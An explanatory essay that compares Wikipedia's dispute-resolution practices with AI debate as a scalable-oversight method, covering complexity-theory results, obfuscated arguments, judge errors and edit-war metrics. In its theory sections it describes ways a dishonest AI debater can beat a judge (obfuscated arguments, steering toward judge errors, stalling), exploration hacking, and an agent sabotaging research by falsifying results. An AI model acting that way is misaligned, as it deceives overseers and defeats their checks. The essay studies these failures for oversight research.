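# What disputes among Wikipedia editors show about AI debate as a method of oversight

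## How Wikipedia settles disputes and how AI debate works

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which made the better case. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone will recognise it after two capable opponents have attacked each other's arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI.

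Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone can edit. Its editors have argued over its contents since it started in 2001, in public and under written rules. The site stores nearly every version of every article, along with editors' discussions, so researchers can see what happened when people with opposing views had to agree on a single text. Supporters of AI debate hope that this kind of conflict helps reveal the truth. Wikipedia's record offers only limited evidence on whether it does, because the two kinds of argument have different aims and end in different ways.

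### A disputed sentence on Wikipedia

Suppose an editor, Ruth, adds a sentence to the article on the United Nations: the organisation exists to keep international peace, but the world has seen 160 wars since its creation. Ruth cites one source for the purpose and another for the number of wars. Omar, another editor, thinks the sentence unfair and wants it gone. (Ruth and Omar are fictional. The sentence is adapted from Wikipedia's no original research policy, where it serves as an example of what not to write.)

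Ruth's sentence satisfies one of Wikipedia's three core content rules, verifiability, which requires that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source. Each half of the sentence has such a source. But the sentence breaks the rule against original research, which forbids editors to combine sources to imply a conclusion that appears in none of them. Most readers will take the sentence to mean that the United Nations has failed, a claim that appears in neither of Ruth's sources. If Ruth replaced "but" with "and" and put "only" before "160", the same two facts would suggest that the United Nations has succeeded.

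The remaining rule, neutral point of view (NPOV), governs what could replace the sentence. Articles must represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) distinguish tone from due weight. Tone is easier to assess. Editors should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions. Due weight is harder to assess because it requires giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in the sources. Editors can still use a biased source. For example, a government's press release is a good guide to the government's position, even though it is a poor guide to whether a policy worked.

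Under Wikipedia's neutrality rule, editors are supposed to describe a controversy without resolving it or settling on a middle position, as Johnson and colleagues explain. People outside Wikipedia often misread the rule as an instruction to find the fair answer. If scholars disagree about the United Nations' record, a neutral article reports who holds which view and how common each view is. Ruth and Omar can therefore disagree about whether the organisation has failed, as long as they agree on what scholars have published about it, which is a smaller question that they can check.

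Wikipedia editors may not add a fact, even one they are certain of, until a reliable source has published it. The verifiability policy used to state that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". If the reliable sources on a subject are wrong, editors who follow every rule will write an article that is wrong too.

Omar reverts Ruth's edit, which means he undoes it. If Ruth puts the sentence back and Omar removes it again, they are close to an edit war. Wikipedia's edit warring page sets a hard limit, the three-revert rule, under which nobody may make more than three reverts to a page within 24 hours. Editors can also be blocked for edit warring more slowly than that, even if their edits are right. While the argument lasts, the article normally goes back to the version from before it began, which helps Omar. Whoever wants to include disputed material has to find a source for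 it and win agreement to include it.

Ruth and Omar should next move to the talk page, the discussion page attached to the article. Wikipedia's dispute resolution page requires discussion there before almost every later step, and comments in the one-line summaries of edits do not count. The goal is consensus. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of an argument matters more than the number of editors who hold it, and "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing. Omar's argument that no source draws Ruth's conclusion is a good one. Ruth might answer it by finding a historian who does. They would then argue about how much weight that historian deserves, and the article would probably be better sourced than before, whoever prevailed.

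If Ruth and Omar get stuck, they can ask for outside help. When a dispute involves only two editors, a volunteer can give a third opinion. Separate noticeboards handle questions about neutrality, original research and the reliability of sources, and on another noticeboard experienced volunteers try to broker a compromise. Ruth or Omar can also open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to weigh in. A bot notifies editors who have signed up to hear about these requests. The people who respond are the closest thing Wikipedia has to a judge, but they chose to take part and may start arguing themselves.

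If Ruth ignores all this and keeps restoring the sentence, the dispute becomes one of conduct and goes to administrators, experienced editors to whom the community has given extra powers. They can warn her, block her account or apply page protection, which limits who may edit the article. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel, ranks above them. Its decisions bind the parties and can include a complete ban. It takes a case only as a last resort, and only if the dispute is not about an article's content, so it will never rule on the 160 wars. But it can remove one of the people arguing about them, which changes who is left to form a consensus.

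Editors can also walk away. The dispute resolution page recommends this to anyone who is losing their temper, because Wikipedia has no deadlines. The discussion may then reach a consensus without the person who left. So when an article is no longer disputed, the opponents may have come to agree, or some of them may have given up.

### Grading the article

Nobody in Wikipedia's dispute process has the job of judging whether an article is better after a dispute, so researchers who compare thousands of articles mostly rely on grades. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia grade articles on a scale that runs from Stub (a few sentences) through Start, C, B and Good Article to Featured Article, with a rarely used A grade just below the top. Any editor can assign the lower grades, but a Good Article needs a review by someone who did not work on it, and a Featured Article must pass a public review by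 several people. Reviewers turn down articles that are in the middle of an edit war, so a fiercely disputed article may miss the highest grades even if the text is good.

Most articles go a long time between grades, and a researcher who wants to know how good an article was in some month of 2012 has to estimate it. The best-known tool for this is ORES, a service that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, introduced in 2015. Its developers took articles that volunteers had graded and trained a statistical model to guess the grade from things a computer can count, such as length, footnotes, headings, links, images and tags asking for a citation. For any version of an article the model gives a probability for each grade, leaving out the rare A. Researchers often turn the six probabilities into one number, the expected grade:

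score = 0 × p(Stub) + 1 × p(Start) + 2 × p(C) + 3 × p(B) + 4 × p(Good) + 5 × p(Featured)

An article with a 30 per cent chance of being a C, a 60 per cent chance of being a B and a 10 per cent chance of being a Good Article would score 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4, or 2.8.

This calculation doesn't check facts. If Ruth's 160 wars were changed to 190, the score would stay the same, and a footnote adds as much to it when the cited book contradicts the sentence as when it supports it. Opponents who challenge each other's claims tend to add text and citations, which raise the score, so a dispute could improve an article's score without making the article more accurate. The score does roughly track the judgement of human graders, and an article with more references gives its readers more to check. But it measures how finished an article looks, and most of the studies that link conflict with quality depend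 on it or a similar measure.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

AI developers train their systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by what they require of the supervisor. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so they approve it because it looks right.

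Asking people more carefully does not remove the difficulty. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) write that people can fail at direct questions because they have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, or the problem takes more thinking than anyone has time for. They add that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. Such a system could mislead its supervisors without intending to deceive them.

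*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. One proposed solution is debate, in which a second system, as capable as the one under supervision, looks for flaws that the judge would miss.

Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a setup that many experiments have used. A judge must choose between two answers to a question about a story that takes tens of minutes to read. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge has not. The experimenters assign one debater to argue for the right answer and the other to argue for the wrong one. The debaters present their arguments, reply to each other and to the judge, and show short excerpts, which are the only parts of the story the judge sees.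 At the end the judge states a degree of confidence in each answer, perhaps 80 per cent for one and 20 per cent for the other.

With AI debaters, that figure becomes the reward. The system that argued for the favoured answer gets a higher reward than its opponent, and training makes both more likely to use the kind of argument that won. The correct answer is not used to calculate the debaters' reward. Judges, however, are told whether they were right on practice questions whose answers the experimenters know. They may also decline to choose an answer if neither case convinces them. Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked their judges for probabilities for this reason. A judge who reports low confidence after a confusing debate does not reach an answer, but avoids a confident mistake that a debater could exploit.

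Judges who have talked with two people who know the story should do better than judges who have talked with nobody, so that result alone would be weak evidence for debate. A better comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer without an opponent. The answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the judge does not know which. If judges do better after debates than after consultancies, the likely reason is the opponent. Wikipedia articles controlled by one like-minded group of editors are a rough counterpart to consultancy, although nobody assigns those editors a wrong answer to defend.

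In the 2018 proposal, unlike in these experiments, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. In its example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. The debaters have followed one line of objections to a point that the traveller can judge, without listing the merits of each place. If both are skilled and chose their best lines, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

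The method proposed in "AI safety via debate" depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper supports the claim with a formal argument under idealised conditions, but treats it as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others. It also proposes debate mainly for training. A system that has learned to give answers that survive attack can later answer users directly, without a debate. On Wikipedia, by contrast, the argument produces the text that people read.

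Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the image, but the judge, a simple image classifier, could not. One program claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. After a debate, it sided with the honest program on 88.9 per cent of images. Part of that improvement came from the judge having only two digits to choose between instead of ten. In a harder version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the dishonest program did not have to name a false digit beforehand and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The honest program still won 74.4 per cent of the time, well above 59.4. The gap between 74.4 and 88.9 suggests that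 it helps to make debaters commit to a claim before they argue. In both versions, the dishonest program could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal, because it could not alter them.

### Learning about debate from people

Irving and his co-authors thought human argument was a useful guide to AI debate, especially argument in court, where experts explain their subject to judges and juries who know nothing about it. They thought that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help with the design of AI debates. Irving and Askell turned this into a research programme. They considered the human judge the uncertain part of debate, and proposed studying judges without any AI, by having people act as the debaters and testing whether honesty is the winning strategy. They expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, so that a judge who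 accepts correction would reach better answers and one who is happy to have their prejudices confirmed would reach worse ones.

Some informal trials showed how easily a debate can go wrong. In one, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because they could not tell what the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout the debate.

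Irving and Askell also listed what a good debate experiment would need. Wikipedia's disputes meet several of the conditions. The false answers are plausible, editors can check many of the facts, the disputes concern real subjects that people care about, and data is plentiful. But the disputes do not meet the first condition, that the experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate, so nobody can say how often the right side won. Ruth and Omar's dispute has no right side in that sense, because their task is to report what the sources hold. They also judge their own dispute, and neither has to defend a position assigned by an experimenter.

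Applying the idea to Wikipedia is thus an analogy. It is one step further from AI than the experiments Irving and Askell wanted, and it cannot test whether debate works. But Wikipedia offers examples that a laboratory study of a few hours cannot, such as disputes that run for years, rules that change partway through, and participants who tire of arguing and leave.

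## When theory says argument should favour the truth

The argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might learn, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tried this with a picture that two debaters could see and a judge could not. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel, and nobody could fake a pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and points to a small rectangle as its green eye. Bob, who has to claim it is a dog, answers that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would reach the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Lying proved extremely difficult once the players knew the game, although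 this was not a formal experiment.

A picture is an easy case because every dispute about it can be reduced to claims about pixels. The formal theory covers much harder questions that can be reduced in a similar way.

### Checking a false total

The theory replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence and the judge only checks it, the class grows to NP. For instance, a huge sudoku grid is hard to fill in but quick to check once completed.

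A second system that attacks the evidence takes the judge further. Alice now wins only if she has an argument x that survives every reply y that Bob could make:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a board game with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process over an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. Play is optimal when neither debater could do better by arguing differently.

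A small version of one of their examples shows how such a weak judge can settle such a large question. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge cannot count them. It can only add and check whether one number is prime. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are two. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them has to be wrong.

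Bob picks 8 to 15. Alice splits that range and claims one prime from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob picks 12 to 15, and she claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15. Alice has to name a number, and she says 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

That took four splits. A range of a million numbers would take twenty, and the judge would still test only one number at the end. If Alice had said six, she could have told the truth at every split and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

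The same halving works for other calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which Alice states what a computer's memory held halfway through a run. Bob says whether the error comes before or after that point, and they repeat this until they are arguing about one step. Alice might change her story depending on which half Bob picks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that if the rules penalise such contradictions, debate can in theory handle a still larger class of problems called NEXP. For these problems, even writing out the proof of an answer can take exponentially long.

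Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets the last step right. Each of the main objections to debate removes one of those assumptions.

### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, so in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) the judge must read across the question and the debate. It does not count anything the debaters write that the judge does not read.

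The trick is to have Alice write out every step of a calculation and Bob name one step that he thinks is wrong. Picture the calculation as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob needs about log₂ s bits to name a gate. The judge reads those, then three more, the gate's output and its two inputs:

queries ≤ log₂ s + 3

The judge would need to read about 33 bits to check a calculation with a billion gates. The paper applies the same trick to the judge's own work to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of queries need grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. The number usually can't be lower, because the judge needs at least log₂ n queries if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, and choosing at random what to read barely reduces this minimum.

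Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum number of queries at around 20 for a question of a million bits. By their formula, a debate whose verdict took a trillion gates to compute would need 43, which is still very few. But each query fetches only one bit, and deciding whether a research method is sound takes a person much longer than reading a bit. The proof still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how the number of queries changes when that power is limited, and whether debates between real language models come anywhere near the theoretical figure.

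### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could pick the false half every time because he could count the primes in it. Suppose instead that Alice offers an argument with 100 difficult steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may know from other evidence that her conclusion is false, but if he has to name the bad step, he can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

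This is an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. It is a counterexample to the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because Alice can produce the argument with little effort, but finding the flaw takes more effort than Bob can give. The judge also has no good rule for deciding the debate when Bob finds no error. A true argument with 100 difficult steps looks just the same, so letting Alice win would reward liars and making her lose would punish honest experts.

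The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by covering only arguments that a debater can write out in full, in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but the method applies to far fewer problems.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins. When Bob reviews a program Alice has written, for example, he can give low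 probabilities to the parts that look risky without finding the bug, and Alice needs tests to show that they work. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

This protection can make an honest prover lose. If a true argument depends on all of its 100 steps and Bob gives each a probability of 99 per cent, he is off by only one percentage point per step, so Alice gains little by disputing any of them. Yet if the doubts are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable way to break up her claim, one in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If she cannot, her claim loses even if it is true. False claims still lose on average, so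 instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in the original definition of stability, and the July 2026 version has a corrected theorem.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue. In their example, Alice has to show that a majority of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and she lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If there is really no majority, she has listed at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. That is a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one entry at random. Ten such checks would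 catch her about 94 per cent of the time. But if she lists 50 papers out of 99, one false entry is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules he can object to the narrow margin instead.

This protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 version guaranteed this only on average across questions, and required Bob to adapt to Alice's particular strategy. However, the number of runs needed grows quickly with depth. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each layer, a debate five layers deep catches a lie with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so the debaters must repeat it thousands of times to be nearly certain of catching one, and each run ends with a human verdict. That is far fewer than the almost ten billion branches in a full search (99 papers at each of five layers), but far more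 than 20 queries. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and collecting their answers.

Breaking a claim into parts causes another problem if the parts depend on each other. Fifty papers that use the same faulty dataset provide little more evidence than one, but a majority vote would count all fifty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can combine this kind of correlated evidence.

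### When the judge makes the mistake

Even a perfect opponent cannot protect a judge who gets the last step wrong. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and is right about every other number. Alice claims there are 26. Each time the range is split, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91, and Bob correctly picks that half. They end up arguing about 91, and the judge sides with Alice even though Bob has made no mistake. A judge who errs on one number in a hundred would do very well on numbers drawn at random, but Alice steered the debate to the number this judge gets wrong.

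Researchers call this judge hacking. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters lead them to. A judge who rarely errs on the first kind may still err often on the second. The post suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, perhaps 1 per cent, and he would use this allowance on 91. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice could then win only with an argument that survives errors in any 1 per cent of the judge's answers.

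The size of that allowance is hard to justify. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was that larger and more expert teams could check some of the answers. Another was that developers could raise the allowance until debate stopped being useful, then lower it a little. That would base the allowance on usefulness rather than safety.

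People also make errors outside arithmetic. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They inferred from the PSPACE theorem that there is some threshold of competence above which the judge no longer limits debate, but they did not know whether people meet it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In trials where a debater used a biased argument, human judges sided with that debater 62 per cent of the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect training to produce judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

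One proposed remedy is a jury. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity matters because jurors can outvote a mistake only if most of them don't share it. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and who err independently, reach a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistake, such as thinking 91 is prime, they are no better than one. And if Alice steers them to questions on which each is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Voudouris and colleagues left open whether jurors should discuss the case, whether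 confident votes should count for more, and whether AI judges should sit alongside people. The first experiments with panels have given mixed results.

### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

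1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in the setting where the company uses it.

Obfuscated arguments and judge errors both threaten the second claim. The first claim can fail on its own if a system avoids trying certain arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues called this exploration hacking and knew of no reliable way to rule it out. The fourth claim depends on keeping the stakes low. In their sketch, the copy of the agent that runs experiments works in a datacentre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset regularly. The system also takes no questions that involve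 value judgements. They did not think anyone could yet turn the sketch into a strong argument.

### How far Wikipedia fits the theory

Wikipedia's record is mainly evidence about the second claim. Seven assumptions behind AI debate help show how closely Wikipedia resembles it. If one does not hold on Wikipedia, the record may make AI debate look less effective than it could be, because argument went wrong there for a reason that a better protocol would remove. The record may also make AI debate look more effective than it would be, because articles came out right for a reason that AI debaters would lack.

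| Assumption | In AI debate | On Wikipedia | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability | Usually two copies of one system | Fails | Either way |
| Opposed incentives | One side's gain is the other's loss | Holds in part | Overstates |
| Separate judge | Debaters have no vote | Mostly fails | Either way |
| Fixed end | Set limit on turns | Fails | Mostly understates |
| No exit | Both sides stay to the end | Fails | Understates, unless silence counts as agreement |
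| Checkable final step | Judge can settle the last point | Holds for sourcing, often fails for due weight | Understates for due weight |
| Truth as the target | The correct answer should win | Fails | Mostly overstates |

Ruth and Omar, the editors who disagreed about the United Nations, might be a historian and a student. If Omar wins because he has more time or knows Wikipedia's rules better, argument looks less useful than it would be between equals. If Ruth wins because she knows the subject, the article may be right without any help from the dispute. An edit history alone seldom shows why an editor won.

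Two Wikipedia editors in a dispute have only partly opposed incentives. They want different wording, but both may want a good encyclopedia, and a compromise could satisfy them. An AI debater trained only to win has no reason to be honest unless honesty helps it win. People may tell the truth simply because they are inclined to, which is why Irving and colleagues proposed making one human debater lie. Some of Wikipedia's accuracy probably comes from editors' good faith, which AI debaters might lack.

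Editors also help decide their own disputes. Ruth can delay a consensus by refusing to accept a good argument, which a debater with no vote cannot do. That makes argument look weaker on Wikipedia than it would be before an independent judge. But outsiders who join the dispute can often read the sources themselves, while the judge in an AI debate may be unable to follow the material at all. In this respect, Wikipedia is the easier setting.

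A limit on turns does not remove the advantage of persistence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience and falls back on a first impression. Without a limit, stamina counts for much more, although an open-ended dispute also leaves time to correct mistakes that a short debate would miss. When editors leave, a false sentence may stand because nobody remains to challenge it. AI debate would prevent this by keeping both sides in place. A researcher who mistakes the editors' silence for agreement will give argument too much credit.

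Wikipedia comes closest to the theory on questions of sourcing, because anyone with access to a cited page can check whether it contains a statement. Due weight is harder to check. For example, the question of whether most historians think the United Nations has failed is much like Li and colleagues' question about a majority of papers. If two-thirds of historians think so, a few random checks would probably expose an editor who claimed the opposite. But no short check can settle a split of 50 to 49, and an AI debater who rested a case on that margin would lose. Wikipedia has no such rule, so its editors can argue about a close split for years. Their failure to settle it would be a poor guide to how AI debate would do on questions that are easier to break down.

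Finally, reporting what reliable sources have published is usually easier than discovering the truth. Developers want to use debate on questions that no publication answers, so good results on Wikipedia may not carry over to those questions. When the sources are wrong, Wikipedia can instead make debate look worse than it is, because the article's error comes from the sources rather than the argument.

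## What edit records show about how disputes run and end

When Omar removes Ruth's sentence about the 160 wars, the article on the United Nations returns to exactly its earlier text. This makes reverts easy for a computer to find. Researchers calculate a short code from the text of each version. If two versions share a code, somebody has undone every edit between them. Researchers can search millions of articles this way, in any language, without reading them.

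The number of reverts is a poor measure of disagreement, because editors also use reverts to remove vandalism. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) found about 1,800 reverts in the article on Benjamin Franklin, which had a peaceful history, but only about 1,100 in the fiercely disputed article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Japan and South Korea claim. Other researchers had counted the words that editors delete from each other's work, but vandalism can distort this measure too. In the article on podcasts, a vandal repeatedly pasted in copies of the text until the page was 20 times as long. Another editor deleted the copies, so by this measure the two seemed to be in a serious dispute.

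Talk pages can also be an incomplete record of disputes. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) found that on the English Wikipedia, articles with longer talk pages tended to have more conflict. Editors on the Hungarian Wikipedia, however, mostly fought in the article itself and seldom explained their reasons anywhere.

### Measuring conflict

Sumi and colleagues built their own measure of controversy, M, from mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other. Each such pair scores the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. Vandals seldom last long enough to make many edits, so a pair that includes one adds very little. The researchers then drop the highest-scoring pair, so that a feud between two people cannot dominate the result, and multiply the rest by E, the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts:

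M = E × (sum of the pairs' scores, without the largest)

Suppose the article on the United Nations has four such pairs:

| Pair | Edits to the article | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 200 and 150 | 150 (dropped) |
| Omar and Lena | 150 and 90 | 90 |
| Ruth and Tom | 200 and 40 | 40 |
| Ruth and a vandal | 200 and 2 | 2 |

The last three scores add up to 132. Five people took part, so M is 5 × 132, or 660.

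The definition of E changed in later work. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the number of people who have ever edited the article. If 300 people had edited the example article, M would be 39,600. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define E the same way.

To test M against human judgement, Sumi and colleagues read random samples of 30 articles at several scores. They judged 8 of the 30 controversial at a score of 50, 18 at 1,000 and 29 at 5,600. They used 1,000 as their cut-off, which means many articles just above it are peaceful.

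M also misses some real disputes. If only Ruth and Omar had fought, the score would be zero no matter how long they continued, even though AI debate most resembles a contest between two opponents. Lopsided disputes also barely register, because a newcomer who never reverts back adds nothing to M. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) describes a common pattern in which an experienced editor reverts a less experienced one several times in quick succession. Editors who retaliate tend to have similar experience. *The colonization of Wikipedia* (Morris-O'Connor, Strotmann and Zhao, 2023) found unbalanced edit wars across a wide range of contested topics. M is best at finding disputes in which several people of similar standing refuse to give way.

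### Where disputes break out

Serious conflict is rare. Sumi and colleagues estimated that about 24,000 of the three million articles on the English Wikipedia in late 2009 were controversial, less than 1 per cent. Fewer than 100 scored above a million on M, their measure of controversy. But most articles attract few editors, and the disputed ones include some of the best-known subjects, so a reader's chance of meeting a disputed article is probably higher than 1 per cent.

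In early 2010, the most contested articles in English included George W. Bush, anarchism, Muhammad, global warming and a list of professional wrestlers. Editors fought over religion, politics and places in all ten languages that Yasseri and colleagues compared, but much of the conflict was local. Spanish-language editors fought over football clubs, for example. Of the 100 most contested articles in English, 67 were not among the 100 most contested in German, French or Spanish. Only Jesus and homeopathy were in the top 100 in all four languages.

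These lists show what editors care about, which may have little to do with how hard a question is to answer. Some contested subjects are also difficult, though. Johnson and colleagues point out that neutrality is hardest to maintain when many sources disagree, events are moving quickly, or editors cannot agree on which sources to use.

### How disputes run over time

M almost never falls, so a graph of M over an article's history rises during a dispute and stays flat during a truce. Yasseri and colleagues sorted the contested articles in their 2012 study into three groups. In some, M rises and then levels off, as it did for the article on the bombing of Dresden. In others, such as the article on Japan, M rises again after each truce. In a few, such as the article on anarchism, it never levels off.

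New events can restart a dispute. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) cites a study by Dammak and Lemmerich of Russian-, Ukrainian- and English-language articles on the war in Ukraine. Reverts became more frequent after the invasion of February 2022 and returned to normal within two weeks. Dammak and Lemmerich thought that tighter limits on editing and growing agreement both helped bring the rate down, but it is impossible to tell from the revert rate alone how much each contributed. *Editorial governance under pressure* reports that edits and the risk of reverts also rose on US politicians' pages around key events of the 2024 election.

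Disputes can also return when there is no news about the topic. In 44 articles about well-defined concepts and facts, Yasseri and colleagues found that a new edit war began about 1,300 edits after the last one. They suggested that this happened because new editors kept arriving who disliked what earlier editors had settled on.

Most contested articles either settled once or never settled, and few went through repeated cycles of dispute and settlement. All the articles that scored above a million were ones that never settled. This is partly a product of the measure, since the score of an article that never settles keeps rising.

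Yasseri and colleagues treat a flat line as consensus, but it shows only that mutual reverts have stopped. Their reading of talk pages suggests that persuasion is often not the reason. They write that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit" and usually end through outside intervention, exhaustion, or one side's clear advantage in numbers. This would be a serious warning for anyone who hopes that argument favours the truth, but it is an impression from reading, and they give no counts. They were also studying persistent disputes, and a disagreement that a good source settled quickly would probably have left little discussion to read.

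Much of the fighting came from very few editors. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M for long periods. Their share was smaller in the unending disputes, where newcomers kept replacing those who left.

### A simulated edit war

In *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012) used a simulation to test whether the arrival of newcomers could be enough to keep a dispute going. Each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the article has a position A on the same scale. When two editors meet, they ignore each other if their opinions are more than 0.2 apart. Otherwise, both move to the midpoint between their opinions.

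Left to themselves, the editors form separate camps that never merge. The article connects them. An editor who finds it too far from their own view changes it, and one who finds it tolerable moves a little towards it:

if |x − A| > ε, then A becomes A + μ(x − A)

if |x − A| ≤ ε, then x becomes x + μ(A − x)

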